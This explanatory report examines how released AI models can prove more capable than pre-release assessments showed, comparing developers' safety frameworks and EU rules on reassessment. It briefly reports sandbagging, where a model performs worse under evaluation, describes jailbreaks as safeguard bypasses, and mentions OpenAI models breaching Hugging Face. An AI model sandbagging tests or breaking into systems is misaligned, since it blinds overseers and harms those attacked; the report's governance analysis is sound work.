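# Re-evaluating released AI models and acting when they prove more capable than assessed

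## How a released model can prove more capable than assessed

Before release, companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network on their own. If a model scores low enough, the company can release it on the basis of an *inability argument*, the argument that the model is safe to offer because it cannot do these things, whatever its users intend.

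A risk assessment can underestimate a model's capabilities. A *deployed model*, one that people outside its development team can use, stays available for months or years, and in that time users and researchers find better ways of working with it. Someone then has to decide whether to repeat some or all of the risk assessment (a *reassessment*) and what to do if the model now looks dangerous. Possible responses range from limiting a few accounts to withdrawing the model.

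### How an assessment before release works

An assessment begins with a threat model, which describes how an attack would unfold and which steps stop most attackers today. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, companies usually develop the threat model with specialists and then choose tests to match. The least demanding test compares the AI model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) with those of an older model that the company already judged safe. A more demanding test checks the model for one skill, such as laboratory technique, that novices need for the attack but lack. The most direct test has novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the attack, with and without the model, to measure how much the model raises their success rate.

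The company needs a *capability threshold* to compare the results with. This is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which a framework or law requires stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses the term "if-then commitments" for the promises that companies attach to these thresholds. For example, if a model can give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, then the company will tighten security, control deployment and monitor use.

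METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published an example procedure for measuring what a model can do (METR, 2024). Evaluators split their tasks into a development set and a test set. They use the development set for *elicitation*, which means drawing out the model's capabilities. They try prompts, tools, extra training (fine-tuning), more computing at run time, and scaffolding, which is software that lets the model run commands, keep notes and carry on through a long task. They then run the model on the test set with a limited number of tokens, score each run and combine the scores. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and their number roughly measures the computing it uses.

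METR counts a failure as spurious if a bug cut off the instructions or the model refused on ethical grounds, and asks evaluators to fix the problem and rerun the task, or to score it as a success. The failure stands if the model reasoned wrongly about a tricky technical point. The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin covers what later elicitation may add. The company compares the score, plus the margin, with the threshold, and decides whether to release the model and with what protections. METR called its recommendations reasoned guesses, which it had not yet tried in a full evaluation.

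### Why the score is a lower bound

A success on a dangerous task shows that the model can do it. A failure shows only that the model did not do it that time, with those prompts and tools. Write $s(e)$ for a model's score under elicitation $e$. The evaluators try a set $E$ of methods and report the best result; over the model's life its users try a set $U$. If users can do everything the evaluators did, then $E$ is part of $U$, and

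$$\max_{e \in U} s(e) \ \ge\ \max_{e \in E} s(e).$$

The inequality does not show how large the gap is. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that a provider's evaluation records only what its own prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning budget brought out, so somebody with a better set-up can get more out of the model. They want providers to publish each figure as a lower bound, together with the test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, makes a similar demand, arguing that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is a claim about a testing configuration.

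In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit as much capability from a model as a well-motivated user could. Its most thorough tier of testing can take several weeks, which is short compared with how long a popular model stays in use.

Average scores further understate what a model can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes a model's average performance from the upper bound it can reach under favourable conditions. For misuse, the upper bound often matters more, because an attacker who can recognise a success and retry easily can tolerate many failures. If a model succeeds at a step one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

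All this assumes that the score measures what it should. A model will score too high if it saw the test questions in training or if the evaluators tuned its scaffold on the test tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that results before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice. It also reports the opposite problem, sandbagging, in which a model performs worse under evaluation than elsewhere. Evaluators who fine-tune a model can also report capabilities that users of a closed service will never reach, because those users may have no way to fine-tune it. Calling the score a lower bound means only that better elicitation could raise it on the same tasks, and the real danger may be greater or less than the score indicates.

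### What can change after release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) traces danger after release to risks the assessment missed and risks that arise when someone later improves the model's performance. A higher score can come from a change in the elicitation methods, users' tools and computing power, the model, or the test.

New elicitation methods can make a released model much more capable at little cost. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed improvements from prompting, tools, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate answers, and better fine-tuning data. They compared these by compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute $C$ and then enhanced performs as well as an unenhanced model trained with $C'$, the gain is $C'/C$. Most of the methods had a gain above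 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Asking a model to reason step by step, which needs no training, had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. The figures came from other researchers' papers, and Davidson and colleagues did not have high confidence in individual figures. Many of the gains also applied to only one domain. Riegler and colleagues cite a newer comparison on 89 computer-terminal tasks, in which pass rates for one fixed model ranged from 20% to 80% depending on its harness (the scaffold and tools around it).

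Users can also get more from old methods by using more computing. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks, and that raising it to 5 million improved performance by about 22% on mathematical and academic tasks. In its July 2026 briefing, AISI warned that evaluations with low token budgets risk underestimating models, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). But on a medical benchmark, every model had levelled off within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, so a released model is more likely to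 prove unexpectedly capable at hacking than at medical advice.

A developer can make a released model more capable in practice without changing the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the number of prompts its customers can send per hour. Autonomous agents that used to stall a few minutes into every hour become usable, and people immediately start building on them.

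Updates change the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers often fine-tune a model again after release and connect it to databases of recent facts. O'Brien and colleagues worry about a series of small updates that nobody assesses. AISI would ideally retest after any significant change to the system, such as adding web search, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. It would also ideally retest after outside developments, such as a new agent framework.

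Sometimes the model and its users haven't changed, but the original test was too weak. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) considers a setting in which models improve faster than researchers can build and validate new benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer separate models of different capability. A test can also have too few hard tasks. AISI estimates how long a cyber task models can complete, but its estimates at the upper end rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI also says that its token cap and simple scaffold understate what the models can do. A better test can also lower an estimate, but that doesn't require anyone to withdraw a product.

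### Why a safeguard bypass is a different finding

A *safeguard* keeps users from reaching a dangerous capability. Examples are refusal training, classifiers that block certain requests or answers, account checks and monitoring. A *safeguard bypass*, or jailbreak, gets the model to do what its safeguards should block. Evaluators who followed METR's guidance had already dealt with refusals when they measured capability, and AISI lists breaking safeguards among its elicitation methods. In that case, a later bypass doesn't change the capability estimate, but the separate claim that users could not reach the capability no longer holds. A bypass may also give users less than the model's full capability. Riegler and colleagues cite work in which jailbreaks cut accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 92%.

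If evaluators tested a model with its refusals left on, a low score alone doesn't show whether the model was unable to do the tasks or refused to do them. The first effective jailbreak may then expose a capability that nobody had measured.

In June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic believed the directive was prompted by a jailbreak that amounted to asking a model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. There was no shared way to measure how much capability the jailbreak had added. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4, on which a jailbreak scores 0 if a publicly available tool gets an equivalent result under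 comparable conditions.

### A worked example

Suppose a company tests a model on 100 hacking tasks, with the threshold at 50%. The model solves 30. Because this is 20 points below the threshold, the company concludes that the model lacks the capability and releases it with only ordinary refusal training. Four months later, an outside group publishes a scaffold that divides each task among several copies of the model and checks every step, and the same model solves 55 tasks with it.

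The model did solve 30 tasks under the company's elicitation, so the original measurement is still correct. But the company inferred from it that no method within users' reach would take the model to 50%, and that inference was wrong. The company relied on it to release the model without stronger safeguards. It may also have relied on it when deciding how heavily to guard the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model), whether to let customers fine-tune the model, and when to test next. The error can also affect newer models. If the company cleared a successor because it scored no higher than this one, in the kind of relative comparison that the Frontier Model Forum describes, that comparison no longer justifies the clearance.

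Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at capability levels below those that look hazardous. Whether the buffer would have worked here depends on its size. The model scored 30%, so an alert line at 35% would not have been reached. Allowing for a gain of 25 points would have required a line at 25%, and the model would then have needed the stronger safeguards from the start.

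The new score of 55% needs checking before anyone acts on it. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of such tasks, the usual 95% interval runs from about 45% to 65%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the rise from 30%, but it is less certain that the model has crossed the threshold. If the outside group tuned its scaffold on the same tasks, 55% is too high. The scaffold may also account for most of the score. Riegler and colleagues built a pipeline around a very small model, and it found all nine flaws planted in a program, while the model without the hand-built parts could trigger none of them. It is therefore worth running the new scaffold with an older public model. If that model also reaches 55%, withdrawing the newer one would remove little danger.

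If the model had scored 55% before release, and the company had put it behind classifiers that a jailbreak later defeated, the estimate would be sound and the failure would be in the classifiers.

### Forms of deployment and of response

The possible responses to the 55% depend on where the model runs. In an app, the developer controls the model, its tools and the version in use. Through an *API*, users send requests to a model on servers that the developer or a cloud partner runs. Users can build their own scaffolds, like the one in the example, but the developer can still cut off their access. If a partner hosts the model and sells access to it, the developer needs the partner's cooperation. With *open weights*, the developer publishes the parameters for download, and anyone can run and modify the model. O'Brien and colleagues consider their proposed restrictions largely unenforceable for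 open-weight models.

A *restriction* keeps the model in service but limits its use, by barring some users, capping the number of requests, switching off features or forbidding certain applications. A *rollback* returns the service to an earlier version, which helps if an update caused the gain in capability but may not help if the gain came from a scaffold that works equally well with the earlier version. A *patch* changes the model or the software around it to close a particular gap while the service continues. *Withdrawal* stops further supply. A *recall* also covers copies that others already have or uses they already make of the model.

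People disagree about who should reassess a released model and who may order action on the results. Some would rely on developers' own commitments. Others want a legal duty to reassess, with *triggers*, which are events, such as a new elicitation method or an incident, that oblige a developer to reassess before the next scheduled date. Proposals include giving governments the power to withdraw a model and copying the recall rules for vehicles, drugs and medical devices. The sharpest disagreement is over open weights. Some people would keep capable models behind an interface so that developers can still act on later findings, while others defend releasing weights that nobody can recall. Much of the dispute is about whether reassessment finds capability gains in time and what finding would justify a withdrawal. The parties also disagree about whether restriction, rollback and patching work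 in use, how reversible closed and open deployments are in practice, and whether product recall rules fit AI models at all.

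## The case for developers' own commitments

A developer that learns its released model is more capable than it thought already has most of what it needs to respond. It holds the weights, so it can fine-tune the model and test it with refusals switched off. It also has records of how people use the model and employs the staff who ran the original tests. If it serves the model through its own app or API, it can tighten a classifier or close an account the same day. An outside body would have to request all of this from the developer and wait for it.

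OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how quickly a company can act on its own evidence. On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The warning was based on evaluation results from the previous few days. After more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, and announced this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. But nobody outside the company was using Astra yet, and holding back a new product is easier than taking one away from customers who depend on it.

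Company commitments also came before the laws. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. GovAI says these frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess risks across a model's whole life, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model.

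These commitments cover released models, since a model's life continues after release. But each company chose its own thresholds, test schedule and decision-makers, and the signatories did not agree on how often, or after what events, a company must test again. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) later compared twelve companies' frameworks. It lists the timing of evaluations as a common element, with tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, but the companies' promises for the period after deployment differ a lot.

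### Anthropic's fixed intervals, and what replaced them

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began with a fixed testing schedule. Version 1.0 required the company to test its models whenever effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. The company also committed to spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between its models and a capability threshold.

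The three-month retest mattered more for released models than the buffer did. If a model would need six times its effective compute to reach a threshold, a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would reduce that margin to 1.2. Most of the methods in Davidson and colleagues' survey exceeded that gain, and step-by-step reasoning alone could take the model past the threshold in the domains where it helps. A sixfold buffer can absorb one modest improvement, so someone has to keep testing the model after release.

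A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to its own rules, according to its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Its latest evaluations had finished three days late. Some had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or sampling several answers and keeping the best. In one domain, the company had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than a minimal risk.

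Version 2.0, of October 2024, extended the interval to six months and dropped the specific figures for elicitation and the buffer. Anthropic said the three-month cycle had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That is plausible, since the three-day delay had been spent on better elicitation, but it doesn't fully explain the missing techniques, which were well known by then. The longer interval helps only if evaluators use it to try the techniques that users will try.

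In Version 2.0, Anthropic also explicitly promised to act if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had. It would first use interim measures, such as blocking some answers or switching to a less capable model in one domain. If those weren't enough, it would take the model out of service and replace it with one below the threshold.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. Until then, it had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the latter unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

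The remaining commitments to delay depend on competitors. In the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), they apply to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay as needed until it matches them. In other circumstances, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. Version 3.4 has no equivalent of the promise to take a released model out of service and replace it.

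In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic added the Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months and covers every model the public can use. For each model, Anthropic describes the capability evaluations, the safeguards and the remaining risk, considers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

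Anthropic commits to look at released models again, but it does not commit to rerun old tests with new elicitation methods. A Risk Report can therefore repeat the score a model received a year earlier.

Anthropic's policy requires an analysis between reports only for new models. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, either from misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) or from automated research. The policy sets no such triggers for models already released, so a new scaffold, a jailbreak or an incident does not oblige Anthropic to publish an analysis early.

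The public could wait about seven months for a revised assessment of a model. Each Risk Report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If somebody published a much better scaffold the day after that date, Anthropic could leave it out of the report about to appear, and the next report might not follow for six months. Anthropic's staff could still restrict the model the day the scaffold came out, and the case for voluntary commitments depends on their doing so.

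### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two documents that bear on released models. The *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own thresholds and procedures. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and under the EU's Code of Practice.

In the newer document, OpenAI accepts that a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. It allows for safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out.

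The wording on timing is looser. OpenAI writes that risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life, including after deployment, and can draw on evidence such as outside research, monitoring after release, lessons from other deployed models, and investigations of serious incidents. It does not commit there to a new assessment when any of this evidence changes.

One clause comes close to a trigger. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, the clause requires it to record its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. For the model in the earlier worked example, OpenAI might write that the justification holds only while no available scaffold adds 20 points. The outside group's result would then show that the justification no longer held. The commitment would be much stronger if OpenAI also had to watch for such conditions and retest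 when one occurred.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also reassesses an existing model if the company significantly changes how it deploys the model, for instance by letting customers fine-tune it, or if an update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. A scaffold built by outsiders meets neither condition, because it changes neither the model nor the terms of access.

Evidence from outsiders could still reach OpenAI through its incident procedure. OpenAI can learn of a possible safety incident from staff, users, regulators, journalists or automated monitoring. It then judges the severity, investigates the cause and contains the incident. This procedure suits misuse of a model better than a published benchmark score, because when a score is published, nothing has yet gone wrong.

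On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement came after the finding about Astra and after another unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) connects both events to the company's work on stronger monitoring and containment during training. OpenAI was still using the existing framework when it classified Astra on 1 September, and it does not appear to have released a finished replacement by late November.

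OpenAI has nevertheless changed its practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Monitoring continues after release, but external deployment is the last stage, so no later move triggers another review.

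### The frameworks side by side

Companies revise these documents often, so what follows applies to the versions named. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) addresses capability gains after release most directly. Microsoft plans to repeat its screening tests on covered models at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. A model that looks capable enough then gets a deeper assessment.

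In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, intervals much like Anthropic's. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it planned only to test its most powerful models "regularly", with alert levels low enough to give warning before the next round. But once a released model has reached a threshold, the company commits to updating its safety case, the argument that the model's protections are sufficient, as evidence comes in from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards) and new threat models.

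Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) focuses on the decision to release a model. Meta would stop developing a model in the "critical" tier and withhold one in the "high" tier until safeguards reduced the risk. These measures apply to new models and cannot affect weights that people have already downloaded.

xAI makes an unusually direct promise about systems in use in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). It would temporarily shut a system down completely if it determined that leaving it running would unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe.

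| Company and version | What restarts an assessment, and how often | Who decides | What the company promises if a released model crosses a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A Risk Report every 3–6 months on all public models; early analyses only for new models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust | A new judgment of risks and benefits in the next report; safeguards for the threshold concerned; no promise to withdraw |
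| OpenAI, both frameworks (April 2025 and May 2026) | Changed terms of deployment; updates with unexpectedly large gains; otherwise at OpenAI's discretion | Company leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Further safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Screening tests at least every 6 months | Executive officers or their delegates | A pause in deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce the risk |
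| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | "Regular" tests; exceptional jumps in capability | Google's internal governance councils | A response plan and an updated safety case |
| Meta (February 2025) | Development and release of new models | A leadership team | Measures for unreleased models only |
| xAI (August 2025) | An imminent threat of mass harm, which starts an emergency response | xAI, with named staff responsible for each risk | A temporary shutdown in extreme cases |

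For the model that rose from 30 to 55, Microsoft's schedule would lead to a new test within six months. Anthropic's would lead to a new report, but possibly not a new test. At the other companies, a retest would depend mostly on whether somebody inside noticed the result and thought it important. None of the six has a clear rule requiring it to retest a released model by a certain date after an elicitation method is published.

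### Whether a promise binds if its maker can change it

A company can avoid breaking its own framework by changing it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI loosened its limits on release in April 2025. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Under the new version, it could release a "high"-risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, found its structure more sensible than the old one, but concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

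thezvi made a sharper complaint about Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. If people choose an employer or argue against regulation because a company has promised to pause, they cannot easily undo those choices when it withdraws the promise.

A company also decides whether its own conditions apply. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, critics told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI models involved seemed to meet the definition of "critical". Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought this followed from a plain reading of the definition. The models had worked through a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI later described Astra as the first model it was designating "critical", so it had evidently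 not given the models in the attack that designation. This decision affected which safeguards its framework required. OpenAI may have had good technical reasons for it, but outsiders could not check them.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is another example. The company revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, explaining that the threshold had proved hard to put into measurable terms. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible, and they show that a company can use its discretion to declare early that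 it has met a threshold, a point that critics of self-assessment tend to leave out.

In reply, developers concede that their promises were never unbreakable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led Anthropic's rewrite, accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause alone, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. He still defends the change, partly because he felt that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. GovAI agrees, on balance, that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It thinks the change's overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

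Anthropic's policy also includes procedural checks. The board must approve each new version, and the company must publish it, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. Employees can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company followed its own main procedures. By design, the review doesn't cover whether the company's conclusions were right, so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time without checking whether the tests in it were out of date.

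Competition is a much stronger argument against promising to pause than against promising to retest. If Anthropic stopped training for a year, its rivals could overtake it. Retesting a model it already sells, using a new scaffold, takes staff time and computing but gives rivals very little advantage. So competition may explain why a company won't promise to withdraw a model, but it is a poor reason for not promising to retest one.

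Developers can also point to restraint that no law required. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. These decisions cost money and deserve some weight, but they concern models that had no customers yet. Anthropic did switch off a model already on sale, Fable 5, in June 2026, but that followed a government directive.

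### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed making companies' self-assessments easier to trust by giving *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work within the company, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. That month, the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged that his company would match the commitment. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, advocated similar steps across the industry.

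Embedded evaluators would be valuable for released models because they could see what happens between reports. If an internal team found that a new scaffold took a deployed model past a threshold, an evaluator with an employee's access could learn of it within days and ask why the company hadn't acted. This would reduce the risk that a company keeps a bad result secret and does nothing about it. If nobody in the company had run the test, embedded evaluators would help only if they could run tests themselves.

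A review that METR published in November gives some idea of how such access might work. METR examined how fast Anthropic's AI development was speeding up, using benchmark scores for unreleased models, other internal data and interviews with staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions. He also said that the project was separate from the embedded evaluators, and that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder for others to check. He cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of showing other companies how to go faster. The same reasons would often apply to a finding about a dangerous capability, so outsiders might learn that evaluators were worried without learning enough to judge whether the company's response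 was adequate.

The pledge gives evaluators access but no power to order a retest or restrict a model. Mathur reports that Amodei himself has proposed legislation that would go further, making independent testing mandatory and letting regulators block releases whose risks they judged unacceptable. Anthropic takes a similar position in its own policy, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough.

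## The case for a legal duty to reassess

A developer that retests a model it already sells takes a commercial risk. The test may be cheap, but if it shows that the model has crossed a threshold, the developer may have to add safeguards that annoy its customers, or stop selling the model. A less careful rival that never runs the test learns nothing and keeps selling. Under voluntary commitments, a company can therefore do better by not retesting. A legal duty to reassess would remove that advantage by requiring every company within its scope to retest.

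A legal duty would also survive a change in company policy. Anthropic doubled its testing interval to six months, and its current policy has no equivalent of its old promise to take a dangerous released model out of service. It could make both changes by approving a new version of its own document, but only legislators can amend a statute. Governments also fight over who may legislate. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* mentions a White House executive order intended to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. But changes to the law happen in public and apply to all the companies at once.

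A developer that finds something alarming in its own tests can largely decide whether anyone outside hears about it. California's legislature gave this as a reason for its AI law, SB 53. It found that not all developers report consistently and sufficiently, and that timely reports would let the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An authority that hears from several companies could also connect their results. For example, if a scaffold raised one company's scores by 25 points, officials could ask the others whether they had tried it.

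Under the EU's rules, a developer may have to reassess a released model even if it has not changed the model. California, New York and Illinois require much less.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers (companies that put a model on the market) of *systemic-risk models*. These are the general-purpose models that face the Act's strictest duties because of their capabilities or reach. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

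*Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the provision, lists four duties. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack.

The duty to assess risks continues after release, because it covers risks from a model's use as well as from its development and first sale. The standard for evaluation also changes, since methods that reflect the state of the art in January may be out of date by December. But Article 55 doesn't specify how often a provider must reassess a model or what should trigger a reassessment. A provider could argue that one good evaluation before release is enough until something changes, and the text alone doesn't clearly rule that out.

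The EU AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (July 2025) sets out in more detail how providers can meet Article 55. Providers may rely on it to show that they comply until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, although it includes a warning that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that does not sign must show the European Commission by other adequate means that it complies. Article 55 therefore binds rivals equally, but the Code's more precise rules, including its timetable, bind only those that sign.

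### Checks between full assessments

The Code's rules on reassessment are in its Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in English. Measure 1.2 combines frequent light checks with occasional full assessments.

A signatory runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout the model's life. It chooses these points itself and must describe and justify them in its safety framework. It can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute used at run time, or what the model has access to, such as tools. For example, a company might promise an automated hacking test every three months and another whenever it raises the limit on customer requests. If the results look worrying, the company must widen or deepen the assessment, or run a full one.

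In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and starts again. It must do this at least before release and whenever certain conditions in Measure 7.6 hold. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

Lighter-touch evaluations have a serious limitation: they do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, including its rules on elicitation. In the earlier worked example, a model solved 30 of 100 hacking tasks before release and 55 with a scaffold that outsiders published four months later. If the developer reruns an automated test with its old scaffold, the model will score about 30 every time.

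Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, should supply information that those reruns miss. It requires signatories to gather information about what their models can do and how people use them. They must consider the methods it lists, though they need not use every one. The methods include watching software repositories and public forums, paying outsiders who find flaws, and supporting public leaderboards and independent research.

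Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards helps evaluators tell whether a model is refusing a task or can't do it. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its published rules, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

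### What forces a new assessment

A signatory must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases a model. In the report, the company explains why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. OpenAI's framework requires a similar list but does not commit the company to retest when one of the conditions occurs. Measure 7.6 of the Safety and Security chapter adds that commitment.

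Under this measure, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its explanation. Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment in the same circumstances, and the updated report must use the results, so rewording the document is not enough.

The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions that the company listed has occurred.
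2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing at run time.
3. People's use of the model, or the systems they build it into, have changed materially or will do so.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
5. Developments have weakened the old evaluations as a guide to real use, materially improved the state of the art in evaluation methods, or otherwise suggested that the old assessment is materially inaccurate.

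The fifth example matters most for a model that nobody has changed. It joins better evaluation methods to the alternatives with "and/or", so better methods alone may require a company to reassess such a model, even if it has harmed nobody. Measure 7.6 mentions evaluation methods but not elicitation. However, the Code's appendix on evaluations requires state-of-the-art elicitation and gives scaffolding as an example, so a better scaffold is a better evaluation method.

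It is less clear whether every material improvement in methods creates the duty. The better reading seems to be that an improvement counts only if it casts doubt on the existing assessment, although the list could also be read to make everything on it count automatically. The fifth example ends with developments that "for other reasons" suggest the assessment is inaccurate, which implies that better methods count because they too cast doubt on it. If so, a new way of measuring persuasion would not oblige a company to repeat its hacking tests. Better elicitation alone can still trigger the duty if it gives the company reasonable grounds to think that its case for release no longer holds, even if the company has not proved its old score wrong.

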